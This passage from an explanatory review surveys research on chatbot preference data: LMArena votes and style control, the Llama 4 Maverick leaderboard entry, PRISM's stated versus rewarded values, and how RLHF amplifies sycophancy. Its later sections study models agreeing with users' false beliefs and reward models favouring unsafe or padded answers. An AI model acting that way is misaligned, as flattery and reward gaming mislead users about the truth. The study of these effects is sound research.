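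On LMArena, people vote on responses to their own prompts, so the people judging a refusal to write something toxic had just asked for it. Other users might choose differently. The feature also seems broader than its label, since it is active in 16% of pairs but only 8.8% contain an explicit refusal.

To test what a model learns from these votes, the researchers trained a small reward model on the LMArena data and ran it on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model scores the best response highest. On the safety questions it was right 8.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe responses. The researchers then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. Accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other questions.

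This is stronger evidence than the regressions provide, because the researchers changed the labels and observed the effect. It shows that a fairly small set of votes, which the feature can locate, caused much of the reward model's poor safety score. It doesn't show that the voters wanted something other than what they chose. Swapping the labels replaces their preference with the researchers' judgment about what a model should learn, which seems right for illegal requests but would be harder to defend for jokes or bullet points. The researchers tested only the reward model, so how the swap would affect a chatbot's behaviour is still unknown.

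### An earlier regression with a fixed list

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) had analysed earlier votes from the same site using a list of 29 properties chosen in advance. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, rated each response on most of the properties. The researchers recorded which response in each pair did better on each property, then estimated all 29 weights together, separately for ten kinds of request and for unsafe requests. This method can't detect the effect of a property missing from the list. But estimating the weights together separates the effect of length, for example, from the effect of how informative the answer is, at least as far as GPT-4-Turbo could measure informativeness.

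They too found that people disliked it when a model admitted its limits, especially when the request was unsafe. People also seemed surprisingly tolerant of errors. A response that differed from another only in having fewer severe errors would win about 63% of the time. The figure was 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor ones, which amounts to no preference. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the response with fewer severe errors won 76% of the time.

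That comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, because GPT-4-Turbo had also decided what counted as an error. Four of the researchers checked its labels and agreed with 85% of them. A person who disagreed with the other 15% would look indifferent to mistakes, while GPT-4-Turbo was more likely to agree with its own labels. People may also have missed some of the errors.

Li, Zhou and colleagues then tried to use the weights to change how often a model wins. They instructed four models to write answers with the three properties that people liked most for each kind of request, or the three they liked least. Two of the researchers judged the answers to 80 questions against reference answers from GPT-4-Turbo. Aiming for the most liked properties raised a model's win rate by 0 to 3.75 points, or at most three of the 80 questions. Aiming for the least liked ones lowered it by 2.5 to 20 points.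 Training on similar preferences may already have given the models most of the properties people like. But with so few questions, the experiment gives only weak support for the claim that the properties with positive weights cause people to prefer an answer.

### Do raters reward citations?

Citations are a useful test because they can make an answer more trustworthy or merely make it look more scholarly. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues studied choices between answers to scientific questions. Most came from SciArena, where 102 researchers judged the 12,249 pairs used in the study. Another 169 pairs came from ResearchQA, which had 31 annotators with PhD-level training. Raters in both datasets could look up the sources.

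The study separates the number of citations from their diversity, which is higher when an answer draws evenly on many sources than when it keeps citing the same few. It also adjusts for length and for how much content one answer has that the other lacks. In SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in the difference in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points, while the same increase for the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. In ResearchQA, the effects were +11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 points for number. These raters seem to have liked a range of sources and disliked repeated references to them.

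Neither dataset can show whether raters prefer answers with citations to answers without them, because every answer included citations. In Movva and colleagues' terms, that preference wasn't measurable.

ResearchQA's raters also penalized answers whose numbered citations did not match the list of references, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. Readers can spot that fault without opening a source, so the penalty is weak evidence that they checked whether the sources supported the claims. Hou and colleagues altered citations experimentally by shuffling the words in titles or changing publication years, and AI judges became less likely to choose the altered answers. They ran that test only with AI judges, and they describe their findings about human raters as correlations.

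Longer answers did slightly worse in SciArena, by a margin that could be chance, and much better in ResearchQA, by 21.4 points per standard deviation. Every pair in ResearchQA compares the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of them usually writes both longer and better answers, the estimated effect of length would include the difference in quality between the models. SciArena's estimate is probably more trustworthy because it covers 23 models and the analysis adjusts for their different strengths.

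### Style control on LMArena

Researchers were already concerned about length by then. Li, Zhou and colleagues cite *A Long Way to Go*, a 2023 paper by Singhal, Goyal, Xu and Durrett on how training on preferences can make models too verbose. The same concern applies to ranking models by votes. LMArena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn votes into a score for each model, so a model that writes long, attractively formatted answers could rank above one that is more often right.

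In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced an adjustment called style control. They added four attributes to the formula, namely the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold passages:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

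Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, each $z$ is a difference in style, and each $\gamma$ is the weight of that difference, estimated from the votes. The difference in length is divided by the combined length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Suppose one model beats another 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1, and its answers are typically 300 tokens long and the other's 200. The difference in length, as a share of the combined length, is 100/500, or 0.2. If the weight on length is 2.5, length accounts for 0.5 of the log-odds, and the remaining 0.5 means the model would win about 62% of the time at equal length. The formula can separate a model's strength from its verbosity only because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others.

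After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length had by far the largest weight of the four attributes. Layout mattered much less, in contrast to the 19 points that Movva and colleagues found for Markdown. Style control allows for the models' strength, which may explain some of the difference, but the two analyses also cover different votes and measure layout differently.

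Arena extended the method in April 2025 to emojis and emotional tone, which a language model classified from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them. Once the formula included tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

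Refusals affect the rankings too. When Movva and colleagues recalculated them after reversing the votes that favoured unsafe answers, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its expected win rate against a previously equal model from 50% to about 66%.

### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and entered a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on LMArena. This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The experimental model became controversial that same month. People who tried the public release noticed that it lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

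LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Meta had partly disclosed this in its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, by attributing the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". LMArena changed its policies, added the public version to the site and published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder (2025) reports that in these battles Llama 4 consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. Neowin reported that the unmodified version later ranked below rivals that were already months old.

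The two versions shared a name and much of their design, so the gap between them suggests how much a developer can gain by tuning a model to what voters choose. We can't tell how much of the gap came from length, layout, emojis or something less visible, because Meta changed them together. The fall after Arena adjusted for tone and emojis suggests that style accounted for some of the gap. Many voters may have enjoyed the experimental model more, so their votes weren't clearly mistaken. The main complaint was that they were voting for a model that other people couldn't use.

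### The leaderboard in late 2026

Arena still uses the Bradley-Terry formula and offers style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of that formula. Style control appears to be the default for ordinary text. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site made the unadjusted formula the default for its search leaderboard, on the grounds that style has different effects there. By April 2026, Arena was publishing rankings both with and without style control for text, images, search and documents. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time.

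Arena has since found other influences on votes. In spring 2026, it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models. Users favoured the model on the left of the screen and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the formula. In July, it launched a leaderboard that ranks models on the factual accuracy of their answers as well as on people's preferences, which addresses errors that voters may not notice.

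### When length and layout are what readers want

Removing the advantage of the left-hand position is uncontroversial, because being on the left doesn't make an answer better. But adjusting for length and layout can remove something that readers wanted, since a longer answer may explain more and a list may be easier to follow than a paragraph.

In the earlier example, raters slightly disliked length, at −0.2 per hundred words, but length appeared to be worth 0.3 because longer answers contained more qualifications, which were worth 1 point each. Suppose one model's answers are 200 words longer than another's and contain one more qualification. Raters prefer them by 0.6. An adjustment based on the apparent value of length subtracts 2 × 0.3, also 0.6, so the two models score the same. The adjustment has removed all the credit for the extra qualification, which raters would value at a full point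 if the answers were equal in length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

There is some evidence that people want length and formatting for their own sake. When Li, Zhou and colleagues looked at requests for advice, the three properties people liked most were rich information, length and good formatting, and length still predicted preference when informativeness was in the same regression. This could mean that people like long advice, or that length stood in for information that the informativeness rating missed, since the regression recorded only which answer GPT-4-Turbo had rated as more informative, and not by how much.

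The evidence on layout is more direct, because individual raters' preferences differ consistently. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to lists, unlike the majority. This preference varied more between people than any other feature they examined. Learning a rater's taste in layout from up to 16 of their conversations improved predictions of their other choices by as much as about 0.01 in AUC. The gain is small, but careless voting would not produce it. A leaderboard or reward model that strips out layout therefore discards a real preference among these raters, and one that rewards lists for everybody gets the preference wrong for nearly a fifth of them.

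Whether to adjust scores for length and layout therefore depends on what the scores are for. The unadjusted ranking is a better guide for someone who will use a model as it comes. Someone who can ask for a shorter answer or plain paragraphs may learn more from the adjusted ranking, since instructions can change an answer's layout more easily than its accuracy. There is a stronger case for some adjustment in training, because a model can learn to pad its answers. But in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made a model more confident and less accurate, so there is reason to check what else the adjustment changes.

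A site could settle the question about layout fairly easily by showing some voters an answer with its Markdown and others the same words as plain text. Any difference in votes would then be due to layout. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials of length and Markdown, but Arena's 2025 analysis of tone and emojis still relied on observed votes. Length is harder to test this way, because shortening an answer usually removes some of what it says.

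## The PRISM dataset: what people say they value and what their ratings reward

PRISM, one of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed, pairs people's ratings of chatbot answers with their own statements about what they want from a chatbot. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected it in late 2023 and describe it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants first completed a survey, using sliders to rate their agreement with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". They then held about six conversations each, on any subject, on their values, or on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. After the conversation, participants judged their top-rated answer on the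 attributes from the survey and said how much each had influenced their choice.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) checks whether people reward what they say they value, using data from 1,396 participants and their ratings of 29,347 answers from 21 models. The survey covered seven attributes: helpfulness, factuality, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints, and fit with the participant's own values. Average importance ranged from 89.6 out of 100 for helpfulness to 54.2 for fit with values. Many participants rated several attributes near the top of the scale, so the paper mainly uses relative importance, which is how far an attribute scored above or below that participant's own average.

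### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Some people rate generously, and some prompts are easy to answer well. If generous raters also tended to write prompts that invite long answers, long answers would get higher ratings even if nobody liked length. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues compared each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, rated by the same person:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha_{\text{conversation}} + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_{12}\,x_{12} + \mu_{\text{model}} + \pi_{\text{position}} + \text{error}$$

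Each $x$ is a feature computed from the answer's text, and each $\beta$ is its weight. The term $\alpha$ accounts for everything that the answers in a conversation share, such as the topic and the rater's generosity. The last two terms before the error account for a model's general advantage and the answer's place on the screen.

Omitted-variable bias can still come from anything else that differs between answers to the same prompt, such as the quality of their advice.

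### What the ratings rewarded

Chen and colleagues designed seven of the features to approximate the seven attributes in the survey. Their stand-in for helpfulness is the similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the prompt, and their stand-in for factuality counts numbers and capitalized words. The other five features are properties the survey didn't ask about. The table shows how much the rating changes with a one-standard-deviation increase in some of these features, relative to other answers to the same prompt.

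| Feature | Attribute it stands for | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | none | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | none | +1.93 |
| Coherence | fluency | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | safety | +0.05 |
| Numbers and capitalized words | factuality | −0.51 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | none | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight even though Kirk and colleagues had told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly to keep length from influencing the ratings. The median answer had 57 words, so the result is about very short answers and slightly longer ones, and we can't infer from it that people would prefer 800 words to 400. In later turns, participants rated two answers from the same model, and the longer one still tended to score higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation. So the preference for length isn't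 just a preference for models that write more.

Which model wrote an answer and where it appeared on screen explain 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all 12 features raises this to 25.6%. The analysis therefore misses most of what made people prefer one answer to another. Accuracy may be part of what is missing, because nobody checked whether the answers were true. A false answer full of dates and names scores as well on the factuality measure as a true one.

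Participants' judgments of their top-rated answers suggest one way that length raises ratings. They judged longer answers slightly more factual and informative (an association of 0.09 on a standardized scale) and answers with lists slightly more helpful (0.07). The count of numbers and capitalized words had almost no association with perceived factuality (0.01). The survey item combined "factual" with "informative", so longer answers may have scored higher because they really were more informative. Participants may also have taken length as a sign of accuracy, or a halo effect may have raised every score for an answer they liked.

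### Do people reward what they say matters?

To test this, Chen and colleagues let each weight depend on the participant's stated priorities. For an attribute such as safety,

$$\text{weight} = \beta + \gamma \times \text{relative importance}$$

If people who say they care more about safety also reward it more, $\gamma$ is positive. With the text measures, $\gamma$ averaged 0.09 points across the seven attributes (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). Knowing that someone puts safety first would hardly help predict how they rate an answer with more caution phrases.

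The result changed when the researchers replaced the text measures with other people's perceptions. For each model, they averaged how safe, factual or creative its answers had seemed to participants in the other half of the sample, after correcting for those participants' own priorities. People who gave an attribute higher priority did give higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it. The average $\gamma$ was 0.93 (standard error 0.23), or 0.85 when all the measures were in the same regression. An intermediate measure, which combined all 12 text features according to how well they predicted perceptions, gave 0.42 alone and 0.33 in the joint regression.

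People who put safety first don't clearly reward caution phrases, but they tend to favour the models that other people find safe. This link between stated priorities and ratings was strongest for helpfulness and fluency, and too weak to distinguish from zero for creativity and fit with values. It was modest for every quality compared with the 52 points that typically separated the best and worst answers to a prompt.

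### Poor self-knowledge or poor measurement

Poor measurement fits the weak result with text measures better than the idea that people don't know what they reward. If people didn't know, the link between their stated values and their ratings should have stayed weak when the measure changed. Caution phrases had no association with how safe participants found an answer, so a person could want safe answers, reward the ones that seemed safe, and still show no preference for caution phrases.

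General quality is another possible explanation. Models that seemed helpful also tended to seem factual and safe, with an average correlation of 0.92, so each model's scores might mostly reflect how good it was overall. Chen and colleagues tested this by mismatching the attributes, for example by pairing the priority for safety with perceived creativity. If only general quality mattered, the mismatched pairs should have shown about as strong a link as the correct ones, but their average $\gamma$ was −0.06. When the researchers removed the quality that all seven perceptions shared, an effect of 0.29 remained. At least part of the link is therefore specific to the attribute.

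It is less clear why perceptions did so much better than text. Averages over many people contain less noise than a measure of a single answer, and these averages cover only answers that the judges had already rated highest. Context also plays a part, because length was worth 1.68 points more in controversial conversations than in unguided ones, and the penalty for refusals was 1.18 points smaller. People can't use one slider to express a preference that changes with the subject. The researchers also planned only the test with text measures as their main test, and added the full comparison later. Having independent judges check the answers for accuracy and safety would show whether people who say they value these qualities reward answers that are actually accurate and safe.

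### Older evidence on self-knowledge

Psychologists have long doubted that people know what drives their judgments. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers asked. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by thinking of plausible causes, so their explanations are accurate only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

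Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, which is closer to the PRISM question. The studies it covers mostly asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they gave each piece of information, then estimated the actual weights from their judgments. Slovic and Lichtenstein found "serious discrepancies" in every study that allowed the comparison. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost every study found at least some correspondence, which they attributed to rules that such experts learn in training.

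Later results vary widely. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of school choice, the importance parents gave to school attributes had an average correlation of only about 0.4 with the weights implied by their choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much better self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they gave each attribute. On average, these reports correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of films. A sample of decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did, so participants weren't just inferring their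 weights from their choices.

Morris and colleagues displayed the attributes on the screen, varied them experimentally, and then asked participants about those same attributes. In contrast, PRISM participants had to judge from the text whether an answer was factual, and Chen and colleagues had to guess which features of the text led to that judgment. The weak result for text measures in PRISM is therefore poor evidence that people lack insight into their own preferences.

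### Requests for shorter answers

Participants also wrote a few sentences of feedback on each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched this feedback for requests about length and found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. These requests predicted how much weight length had in a person's ratings. A participant who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations would have a length weight about 3 points lower than someone who never mentioned length. If their weight would otherwise have been the average, 5.56, they would still reward longer answers, but only about half as much.

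The link held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so it doesn't depend on people explaining ratings they had already given. Relative priorities from the survey added no detectable information about the weight on length. But the survey never asked about length, and a slider for it might have been as informative as the requests. The search rules caught only about a fifth of the requests that an independent reader would have found, so the size of the link is uncertain.

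The reasons people gave for particular choices were less useful for this purpose. When participants said they had chosen an answer because it was factual, they usually also rated it as factual (a standardized association of 0.55). Their reasons had almost no relation to measured features such as length (0.045). Participants gave both their reasons and their ratings after the conversation, in response to similarly worded questions, which probably inflates the first figure. A developer who wants to know whether length influences the ratings would learn little from asking raters whether an answer was factual, helpful or safe.

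### Recovering one person's weights

People seem to differ in what they reward. Chen and colleagues measured ratings relative to each person's spread of scores, and estimated that the weight on length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers when other features are equal.

Identifying those people is much harder. The researchers randomly split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights separately in each. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. The differences could still be real, because simulated participants with real differences of the estimated size gave a correlation of just 0.044 for length. There are too few ratings per participant. Six conversations with four answers each give 24 ratings, and subtracting each conversation's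 average leaves 18 independent comparisons for estimating 12 weights.

The simulation allows a rough estimate of how many conversations would be enough. If noise shrinks in proportion to the number of conversations $n$, the share of the variation in estimated weights that reflects real differences between people is

$$\frac{n}{n+k}$$

A typical participant has six conversations, so each half contains three, and a correlation of 0.044 at $n = 3$ implies that $k$ is about 65. With all six conversations, only about 8% of the variation in estimated length weights would reflect real differences between people, so the best guess about a person would be very close to the average for everyone. Reaching 50% would take about 65 conversations per person.

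Fewer observations can be enough when preferences are simpler. *Should I State or Should I Show? (2026)* reports that AI agents predicted people's decisions about risk better from those people's past choices than from their descriptions of their own preferences, and that as few as two choices could be as informative as a description. A standard economic model that uses a single number for each person's attitude to risk predicted these decisions about as well as the agents did.

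### What personal information adds

Poorly estimated weights are of little use for prediction. A model that gave everyone in PRISM the same weights picked the higher-rated answer in 65.8% of pairs. No kind of personal information improved this by more than 0.13 percentage points. Written feedback added that much, as did, less certainly, a person's past liking for particular models. Survey priorities didn't detectably improve the predictions, and demographic information made them worse. A better pooled model, which let features combine in more complicated ways but used no information about the individual, gained 1.11 points.

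*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalization on people instead of stored ratings, bringing back 530 participants two years after the original study. 92% still agreed with what they had written about how an AI should behave, so changes of mind probably don't explain much of the gap between statements and ratings. The researchers trained one small model on everyone's PRISM ratings, and another that also learned a short numerical profile of each participant from that person's ratings.

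In blind comparisons of first answers, participants chose the personalized model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the original model 22%, and a version given a written profile of the participant 17.7%. The difference between the personalized and pooled models was borderline statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when participants ranked the models after a full conversation.

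Length mattered here too, with each extra 100 characters in a first answer raising its odds of being the favourite by 57%. The version with written profiles did badly largely because its answers were the shortest. After adjustment for length, the personalized model still had a significant advantage over the original, but much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared. The personal profiles may therefore have captured some tastes besides a liking for longer answers.

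## Agreement with the user in preference data, and how training amplifies it

Nobody checked whether the answers in PRISM were true, so its ratings can't show how people respond to an answer that both pleases and misleads them. The clearest case is a model agreeing with a false belief the user has stated. This kind of sycophancy drew wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, but researchers at Anthropic had already looked in 2023 for its source in preference data.

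*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta deferred to users in several ways. For example, when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. All five had learned from human feedback, so the researchers asked whether that feedback rewarded agreement.

### Agreement as a predictor of raters' choices

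The researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 attributes, such as truthfulness, politeness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. For each attribute, GPT-4 picked the response that had more of it or called a tie. The researchers then used Bayesian regression to fit a weighted sum of these comparisons to the raters' choices, estimating all the weights together. They started by assuming that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, then updated on the data.

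The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so the 23 attributes predicted choices almost as well as the full text did. No single attribute changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone, which can hide errors, was stronger. Truthfulness also helped a response win.

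This regression can separate agreement from politeness, or from truthfulness as GPT-4 judged it, as long as the two vary independently across pairs. It could not reliably separate agreement with the user's stated beliefs from agreement with beliefs the user only implied, because the two overlapped too much, so the researchers reported their combined effect. When they refitted the model with one attribute left out at a time, agreement stayed near the top. This gives some reassurance that omitted variables don't explain the result, but only for variables similar to the attributes on the list.

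A more serious limit is that the regression has a single weight for agreement, whether the user is right or wrong, so the positive weight could come entirely from conversations in which the user was right. Adding truthfulness as a separate attribute doesn't solve this, because the regression has no interaction term for agreement and truthfulness. The result shows that raters tended to choose answers that took the user's side, averaged over everything users believed, but it doesn't show whether they would do so when the user is wrong, as with the parent who blames sugar.

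### Agreement with valid and invalid claims

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, added the missing distinction by having a language model judge whether each claim a user made was valid, invalid, contested or something else. The model also placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The table shows how often the chosen response was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable, in percentage points.

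| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The most common result in all three datasets was a tie. In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the preference for agreement was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Some of the weight on agreement in the 2023 regression therefore probably came from raters who rewarded a model for agreeing with a user who was right.

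The bias toward agreement looks worse in Chatbot Arena. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters chose the more agreeable answer far more often than the less agreeable one. Some of these voters were probably judging answers about their own behaviour.

These margins aren't adjusted for length, detail or anything else that might accompany agreement. If the agreeable answers on Chatbot Arena also tended to come from better models, the +23.4 would partly reflect the quality of those models. The 2023 regression adjusts for other attributes but doesn't account for whether the user was right, while the 2026 analysis accounts for whether the user was right but doesn't adjust for other attributes.

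### Persuasive false answers against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also tested more directly whether people and reward models choose falsehoods. They collected 266 misconceptions, including the belief that sugar makes children hyperactive, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception they prepared three replies to a user who believed it: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed. The agreeing reply was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections were not selected this way. The test therefore shows how raters respond to unusually convincing falsehoods, and they would presumably choose typical falsehoods less often.

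The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. A preference for detail could explain much of this result, because the bare correction had none. The reward model usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

Five crowdworkers then compared each reply that agreed with the user's misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. They too tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers could not look anything up, and they were not the user who held the belief. They are therefore unlikely to have made mistakes because they wanted their own opinions confirmed, unless they happened to share the misconception.

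To measure how such scoring affects a model's output, the researchers also instructed a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 responses for each of the hardest misconceptions, and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. About 75% of the selected responses were sycophantic, compared with about 25% if the scorer had always preferred the truth. For many of these misconceptions, then, the reward model scored a sycophantic response above an available truthful one.

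### How training amplifies a small preference

An effect of 6 points on raters' choices may seem too small to worry about. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes such an effect larger. They start from the exact solution to the usual training objective. It is convenient to write $\tau = 1/\beta$ for the tilt strength, which is high when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is low. Training then multiplies each response's starting probability by a weight $w(A) = e^{\tau r(A)}$ and rescales, so its new probability is

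$$p(A) = \frac{p_0(A)\,w(A)}{E_0[w]}$$

where $E_0$ means the average over the starting model's responses to the prompt. Now let $g(A)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The share of agreeing responses was $E_0[g]$ before training and is $E_0[g\,w]/E_0[w]$ afterwards. The change is

$$\frac{E_0[g\,w]}{E_0[w]} - E_0[g] = \frac{E_0[g\,w] - E_0[g]\,E_0[w]}{E_0[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(g,\,w)}{E_0[w]}$$

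The denominator is always positive, so the change has the same sign as the covariance. Training therefore raises a behaviour exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the starting model's responses. The derivation is not specific to sycophancy, and $g$ could also measure length or refusals.

Suppose 20% of the starting model's responses agree with the parent about sugar, agreement earns one extra unit of reward, and the tilt strength is 1. Each agreeing response then has $e$ (about 2.72) times the weight of a correction, and the new share is

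$$\frac{0.2 \times 2.72}{0.2 \times 2.72 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 40\%$$

With a tilt strength of 10, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.1, a much smaller preference is enough. A 6-point advantage in raters' choices corresponds to log-odds of about 0.24. Multiplying this by 10 in the exponent raises the share from 20% to about 74%.

Shapira and colleagues also point out that training has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with a false belief to begin with. If agreeing earns one extra unit of reward, a tilt strength of 1 raises the share of agreeing responses from 1% to only 2.7%, though a tilt strength of 10 would raise it to over 99%. Real training only approximates the exact solution, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts for any particular model.

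### Pairs that set agreement against correction

The extra reward for agreement has to come from the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues call a pair mixed if one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Only mixed pairs can raise the reward of agreeing answers relative to correcting ones, or the reverse, because agreement cancels out of other pairs. When raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers equals the average, over mixed pairs, of the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. Under very light training, the sign of this difference determines whether sycophancy rises or falls, because $e^{\tau r}$ is close to $1 + \tau r$ when $\tau$ is small, where $r$ is the reward and $\tau$ is the strength of training.

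The gap can be negative even when agreeing answers win most mixed pairs, because a few answers that lose badly can outweigh many that win narrowly. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0. Four in five agreeing answers are plausible and have a reward of 0.5, so each beats a correction 62% of the time. The rest are absurd and have a reward of −2.94, so each wins only 5% of the time. Agreeing answers are then more likely to win than lose in 80% of mixed pairs, and they get 51% of the votes overall. But their average reward is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2.94, or −0.19, so light training would make the model agree less.

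Heavier training would reverse that. At a tilt strength of 1, the average weight of the agreeing answers is 0.8 × $e^{0.5}$ + 0.2 × $e^{-2.94}$, about 1.33, compared with 1 for the corrections. The share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 25%, because training removes most of the absurd ones and makes the plausible ones more common. A developer who checked for sycophancy early in training could see an improvement that later disappears.

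Votes are also a less reliable guide to rewards when no set of scores fits the choices exactly, which can happen when raters want different things. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the average log-odds in mixed pairs favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07.

### What reward models favour in practice

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others they challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 responses, half with an instruction to support the user and half with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored every response.

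On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, responses that agreed with the user had a higher average score than responses that corrected the user. The figure was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They used best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, so a larger N means stronger optimization. The responses came from a different language model with no instruction to agree or correct. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. This result wasn't guaranteed, because the gap was measured on responses written under instructions to agree or correct, while the test used ordinary ones. But the same reward model scored both sets of responses, so the test does little to explain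 why that model favoured agreement.

Style is one possible reason, because a response written under an instruction to support the user may be more encouraging and hedge less. The researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. A few prompts are also odd test cases, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

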